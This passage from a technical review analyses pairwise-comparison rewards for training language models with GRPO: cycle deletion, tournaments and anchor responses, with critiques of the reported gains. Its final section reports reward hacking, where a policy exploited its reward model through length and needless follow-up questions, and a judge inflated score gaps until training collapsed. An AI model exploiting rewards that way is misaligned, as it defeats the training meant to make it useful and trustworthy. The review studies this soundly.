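As an earlier section explained, the deletion method leaves a group without cycles unchanged, and training then treats its net wins like win rates with ties counted as half a win. The first example in this reference, in which A beats everything, B beats C, C beats D, and B and D tie, shows this:

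| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net wins | 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Win rate | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Advantage from either | 1.60 | 0 | −0.53 | −1.07 |

Any gain over this kind of win rate must therefore come from groups with cycles. The main judge prompt produced cycles in 6.7% of the groups of four from RewardBench 2. At that rate, about 67 of the 1,000 training prompts would have cycles. If cyclic triples are equally common in larger groups, about 60% of groups of eight would contain a cycle.

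The paper doesn't give the group size for the main runs. It describes sizes up to eight as typical, tests sizes from four to seven in one experiment, and uses sixteen candidates in another. Depending on the group size, the deletion may have changed the rewards for one prompt in fifteen or for more than half. Responses from a single model are also probably closer in quality than those in RewardBench 2, which would make cycles more common.

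The paper and its appendices don't specify how the win-rate baseline treats ties either. Elo counts a tie as half a win, and HodgeRank records it as a difference of zero, which has the same effect. If ties count for nothing in the win rate, a response with one win and two ties gets the same score, one third, as a response with one win and two losses. If ties count as half a win, their win rates are two thirds and one third. A program that gives no credit for ties would therefore lose information that the deletion method keeps, even in groups without cycles.

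### Other ways of resolving the cycles

Liu and colleagues also trained the larger model with several alternatives and tested each on Arena-Hard:

| Treatment of the verdicts | Overall | Code | Maths | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 58.8 |
| Delete a random verdict from each cycle | 51.6 ± 0.9 | 49.8 | 46.6 | 58.4 |
| Reverse a random verdict in each cycle | 51.0 ± 1.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 57.0 |
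| Rank Centrality | 49.9 ± 0.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| Plackett-Luce | 51.5 ± 1.5 | 50.0 | 47.4 | 57.2 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 | 51.6 | 47.4 | 58.4 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 53.2 | 47.2 | 58.3 |

HodgeRank is the best control because it deletes no comparisons. As an earlier section showed, when the judge compares every pair, training with HodgeRank is the same as training on win rates that count each tie as half a win, even in groups with cycles. Topological Consensus Rewards beat HodgeRank by 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.67.

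The Arena-Hard results give little reason to think that deleting verdicts helps. If the win-rate baseline counts ties as half, it and HodgeRank are the same reward for GRPO, so the 0.9-point difference between them is noise. This noise is more than twice the 0.4-point gain from deletion. If the baseline ignores ties, better treatment of ties may explain the 0.9 points, which leaves only 0.4 for deletion.

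Random deletion also leaves a graph without cycles, but it scored the same as win rate, so removing contradictions wasn't enough to improve training. If deletion helps, it's probably because it removes incorrect verdicts.

Liu and colleagues take the reversal result as evidence that cycles come from random uncertainty rather than firmly held wrong beliefs. The experiment can't show this, because the program picks which verdict to reverse at random. In a cycle of three with one error, it reverses a correct verdict two times out of three. Reversal also scored only 0.6 points below win rate, which is within the noise.

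The Rank Centrality result may come from a mistake. The method uses a walk that keeps moving from a response to one that beat it, so it visits good responses most often. In the printed pseudocode, the walk goes from winner to loser, which would give the worst responses the highest rewards. If the training code did the same, the experiment didn't test Rank Centrality. The writing score fell from 55.3 before training to 49.8, which fits this explanation, but the maths score rose from 45.0 to 50.0, which doesn't.

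The Plackett-Luce baseline, a form of Bradley-Terry fit, gives a reward of minus infinity to any response that beats none of the others, so the program must limit it to a finite value. If the other three responses in a group of four have similar rewards, the advantages are close to 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, and training mostly teaches the model to avoid the worst response. The baseline still had a matching win rate, so Arena-Hard may not be very sensitive to small differences between rewards.

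### Different prompts, judges and optimisers

The next experiment gave Qwen3-32B four different sets of judging instructions and trained the larger model on the resulting rewards. These are the Arena-Hard scores:

| Instructions to the judge | Groups with a cycle | Win rate | Cycles removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long list of weighted criteria, avoid ties | 6.7% | 50.6 ± 1.5 | 51.8 ± 0.9 |
| Two short paragraphs, avoid ties | 6.3% | 51.2 ± 0.7 | 52.9 ± 1.1 |
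| Safety first, then helpfulness; avoid ties | 5.7% | 50.2 ± 1.1 | 51.4 ± 1.1 |
| Same criteria, but tie whenever in doubt | 2.3% | 51.6 ± 0.9 | 52.4 ± 0.8 |

The method's average lead over the win-rate baseline was 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.33 if the runs are independent. This is the best evidence on Arena-Hard that the method really beats the baseline, but it doesn't show whether ties or cycles are the reason.

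Telling the judge to declare a tie whenever in doubt raised the score for win rate from 50.6 to 51.6. That is almost as high as the 51.8 for removing cycles with the original instructions, and it only required a different prompt.

The first row of the table should match the main experiment, which used the same instructions, model and optimiser. But the main experiment's results are 51.6 for win rate and 52.9 for removing cycles, each about a point higher than in the table. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which is about as large as the effect being measured.

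Liu and colleagues ran further tests with the smaller model, comparing three judges and group sizes from four to seven, but they show the results only as plots. Removing cycles did better than win rate every time. Larger groups contain more cycles, so if removing cycles produced the lead, we would expect the lead to grow with group size. Liu and colleagues say only that the lead varies. Both methods did best with groups of six.

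They also trained the smaller model on scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model fitted to 40 million preference pairs. The trained model reached 50.0 ± 0.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 52.5 for their method and between 48.8 and 49.3 for DPO and an iterative version of it. The comparison with Skywork doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the Skywork run used GRPO and the 52.5 matches the GSPO result in the main table. Training on win rates with GSPO, without any deletion, reached 51.9, so the judge's comparisons and the optimiser can explain 1.9 of the 2.5-point difference.

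Liu and colleagues used their rewards only with GRPO and GSPO, so their results aren't evidence that the rewards work with PPO or Q-learning.

### Tournaments

A tournament needs fewer comparisons than judging every pair. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports using a search engine and a web browser. The model wrote eight reports per question, and Qwen2.5-72B judged them by criteria that GPT-4o had written for that question.

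In the simpler version, the judge compares reports in pairs and the winners go on to the next round until one is left. Each win earns a point. The program shuffles the reports, repeats the tournament several times and adds up the points. In the other version, the judge picks the best two reports out of every four until only two are left.

These are some of the scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports:

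| Reward | After one pass through the data | After two |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per report | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Scores for each criterion, combined | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Scores for each criterion, normalised separately | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One knockout tournament | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockout tournaments | 46.3 | 55.0 |
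| Eight best-two-of-four tournaments | 41.2 | 55.1 |

The model scored 32.1 before training. Yang and colleagues report a gain of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, but 4.52 is the gain over win rate. Normalising each criterion's scores separately did slightly better than win rate after two passes, and the gain over that baseline is 4.38.

Each number comes from a single run, and the pattern looks erratic. Three tournaments were the best setting after one pass and one of the worst after two. Adding a fourth tournament lowered the score after one pass by six points, even though it gives the program more information about each report. Yang and colleagues suggest that different designs suit different stages of training, but chance seems to us at least as likely an explanation.

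They tried ten tournament settings but only one version of win rate. The ten settings averaged 47.1 after one pass and 51.8 after two, 0.9 and 1.2 points above win rate, with a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points between settings. Much of the reported gain may therefore come from picking the best of ten runs.

A single knockout tournament also tests whether consistency is enough. A report drops out after its first loss, so the seven verdicts can't form a cycle, and every winner ends with more points than the report it beat. The reward is therefore always order-consistent. It still scored 3.9 points below win rate after one pass and 0.4 below after two. Half of the reports get no points, and the second-best report has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round.

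### One anchor per prompt

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes comparison-based training of a much larger model. Beam is an open-weight language model with 501 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion at a time. To make Beam more helpful in conversation, Reflection gave every prompt a fixed anchor response. A judge compared each new response with the anchor and rated it on a five-level scale from strongly worse to strongly better.

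For each prompt, the new responses were either all placed before the anchor or all placed after it, so a bias towards the first position affects the whole group equally, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The choice of anchor mattered too. The model got near-maximal rewards against weak anchors at the start of training, and by the end it also got them against responses from mid-sized models.

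Reflection also tried scoring responses separately, but the scores within a group covered only about a quarter of the available range. Reflection subtracted a penalty for long answers from the reward, and that penalty has more influence when the quality scores are close together. Without the penalty, the narrow range shouldn't matter, since GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Reflection doesn't compare models trained with the two kinds of reward, so we can't tell how much the pairwise comparisons helped.

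Reflection's study is the only one in this section that checked an automatic judge's predictions against human ratings of the trained model. The judge predicted that Beam would beat GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time. This supports the judge's accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about the reward, because the final model also learned from supervised examples and from a second model trained on coding and reasoning. Improvements to the supervised stage alone had raised the model's rating by about 100 Elo points before reinforcement learning began.

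### Judges that score and rewards that rank

Song and colleagues used comparisons to train a judge that scores one response at a time. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the judge's scores, improved from 47.9% to 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with known answers. It reached 56.6% when the judge scored each response four times and the scores were averaged. Training with RM-R1, a judge that compares responses in pairs, gave a lower result for a similar amount of computation.

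Qwen2.5-14B improved from 53.3% to 65.0%, close to the 66.6% reached by a model trained on the correct answers with four times as much data. These results don't depend on an AI judge's opinion. But the judges were trained on different data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving each response one consistent score.

Choi and colleagues compared GRPO with GOPO, which uses only the ranks of the rewards. Both methods used the same scalar reward models, so there were no cycles to remove, and the comparison doesn't show whether removing them helps. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarise posts and to chat. GPT-5 then compared the two methods' responses. At the end of training, GOPO won 49% to 59% of the comparisons, depending on the model, task and sampling temperature, with an average of 54%.

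GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps, which may be partly because its advantage values are larger. Choi and colleagues report that GOPO moved away from the starting model faster, but they compared the methods after equal numbers of steps, not at equal distances from that model.

### What judging costs

For n responses to a prompt, the methods need the following numbers of judge calls:

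| Method | Calls | With eight responses |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 |
| Four opponents per response | 4n | 32 |
| Knockout tournament, repeated M times | M(n − 1) | 7 per tournament |
| Best two of four, repeated M times | depends on n | 3 per tournament |
| One anchor | n | 8 |
| Separate scores | n | 8 |
| One ranking of the whole group | 1 | 1 |

Some calls take more compute than others. A best-two-of-four call includes four responses, and a group ranking includes all of them. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, training took 11.5 hours with separate scores, 88.6 hours with all pairs and 67.8 hours with three knockout tournaments. Training with one knockout tournament took 59.7 hours, even though it uses fewer calls than separate scores. Part of the difference may be because later rounds have to wait for earlier ones and every comparison includes two long reports.

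Song and colleagues' judge took 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 for RM-R1. Training the judge took an extra 22 hours but later saved 61. Liu and colleagues report that deleting cycles takes under a millisecond for groups of up to eight, compared with 1 to 10 seconds for the judge's verdicts.

### Gains from comparing and gains from consistency

We can separate the two kinds of gain where a study reports the necessary baselines:

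| Change in the reward | Experiment | Scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores to win rate | Arena-Hard, 14B | 48.4 to 51.6 | 3.2 |
| Separate scores to win rate | Arena-Hard, 8B | 50.2 to 51.9 | 1.7 |
| Best separate scores to win rate | Research reports, one pass | 42.8 to 46.3 | 3.5 |
| Best separate scores to win rate | Research reports, two passes | 50.7 to 50.6 | −0.1 |
| Win rate to cycles removed | Arena-Hard, 14B | 51.6 to 52.9 | 1.3 |
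| Win rate to cycles removed | Arena-Hard, 8B | 51.9 to 52.5 | 0.6 |
| HodgeRank to cycles removed | Arena-Hard, 14B | 52.5 to 52.9 | 0.4 |
| Win rate to random deletion | Arena-Hard, 14B | 51.6 to 51.6 | 0.0 |

Scoring responses separately or ranking them as a group puts them all in a single order, so neither method can produce a cycle. On Arena-Hard, models trained with either method did worse than models trained on win rates from pairwise preferences with the cycles left in. The extra information from comparing pairs seems to have helped more than consistency.

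Even the gains from comparing may come partly from weak baselines. Liu and colleagues gave the judge a long list of weighted criteria for comparisons but a much shorter prompt for scoring. Scores from 1 to 10 also produce many ties, and the judge gave only one score per response. Song and colleagues' judge gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of test pairs. Averaging two scores per response reduced this to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.5%. Comparing also did not always do better. When Yang and colleagues normalised each criterion separately, separate scores caught up with win rate after two passes.

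### Consistent rewards that models exploited

Beam's training shows that a reward without cycles can still fail. With a fixed anchor, every response has one score, so contradictions within a group are impossible. But in Reflection's first attempt, the model's rating peaked early and then collapsed because the policy had learned to exploit the reward model. A second attempt, with stronger judges and anchors, stopped improving early.

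The third attempt worked after Reflection fixed specific exploits. The judge preferred long answers, so Reflection counteracted this with a length penalty. The model had also begun to ask needless follow-up questions, a habit it had learned from other training tasks that required asking users for missing information. Reflection added two graders that lowered the reward, one for unnecessary content such as these questions and another for withholding an answer.

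Reflection also estimated how fast such habits spread. Let π be the share of responses that show a habit and g the number of within-group standard deviations by which the habit raises the reward. The log-odds of the habit then grow at a rate proportional to

g × π × (1 − π)

A habit that appears in 10% of responses therefore grows at a rate proportional to 0.09g, and one that appears in half of them at 0.25g. Reflection fitted the constant on one run and used a related equation to predict reward gains across 318 runs, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. If a judge always prefers longer answers, g is positive for length and there are no cycles to delete, so the habit of writing longer answers spreads.

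Song and colleagues saw a different failure while training their judge. They rewarded it with the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred response would win, so it could always increase its reward by widening the gap between scores that were already in the right order. It kept widening the gap until training collapsed. Training was stable when they rewarded each score only for being on the correct side of the other response's average score.

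An evaluation can miss exploitation if its judge shares the biases of the judge used in training. Yang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge in both training and evaluation. Liu and colleagues and Choi and colleagues used different models for the two roles, which is better, but different AI judges can still share biases. Apart from Beam and the judges, all the trained models in this section had 14 billion parameters or fewer. A larger model may find more flaws in a reward, and its responses may differ in subtler ways that make the judge less reliable.

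Human preferences can also shift during training. Reflection collected new ratings every two weeks and found that raters cared most about coverage while the model was weak and more about focus once it had improved. A judge calibrated only at the start would have kept rewarding coverage.
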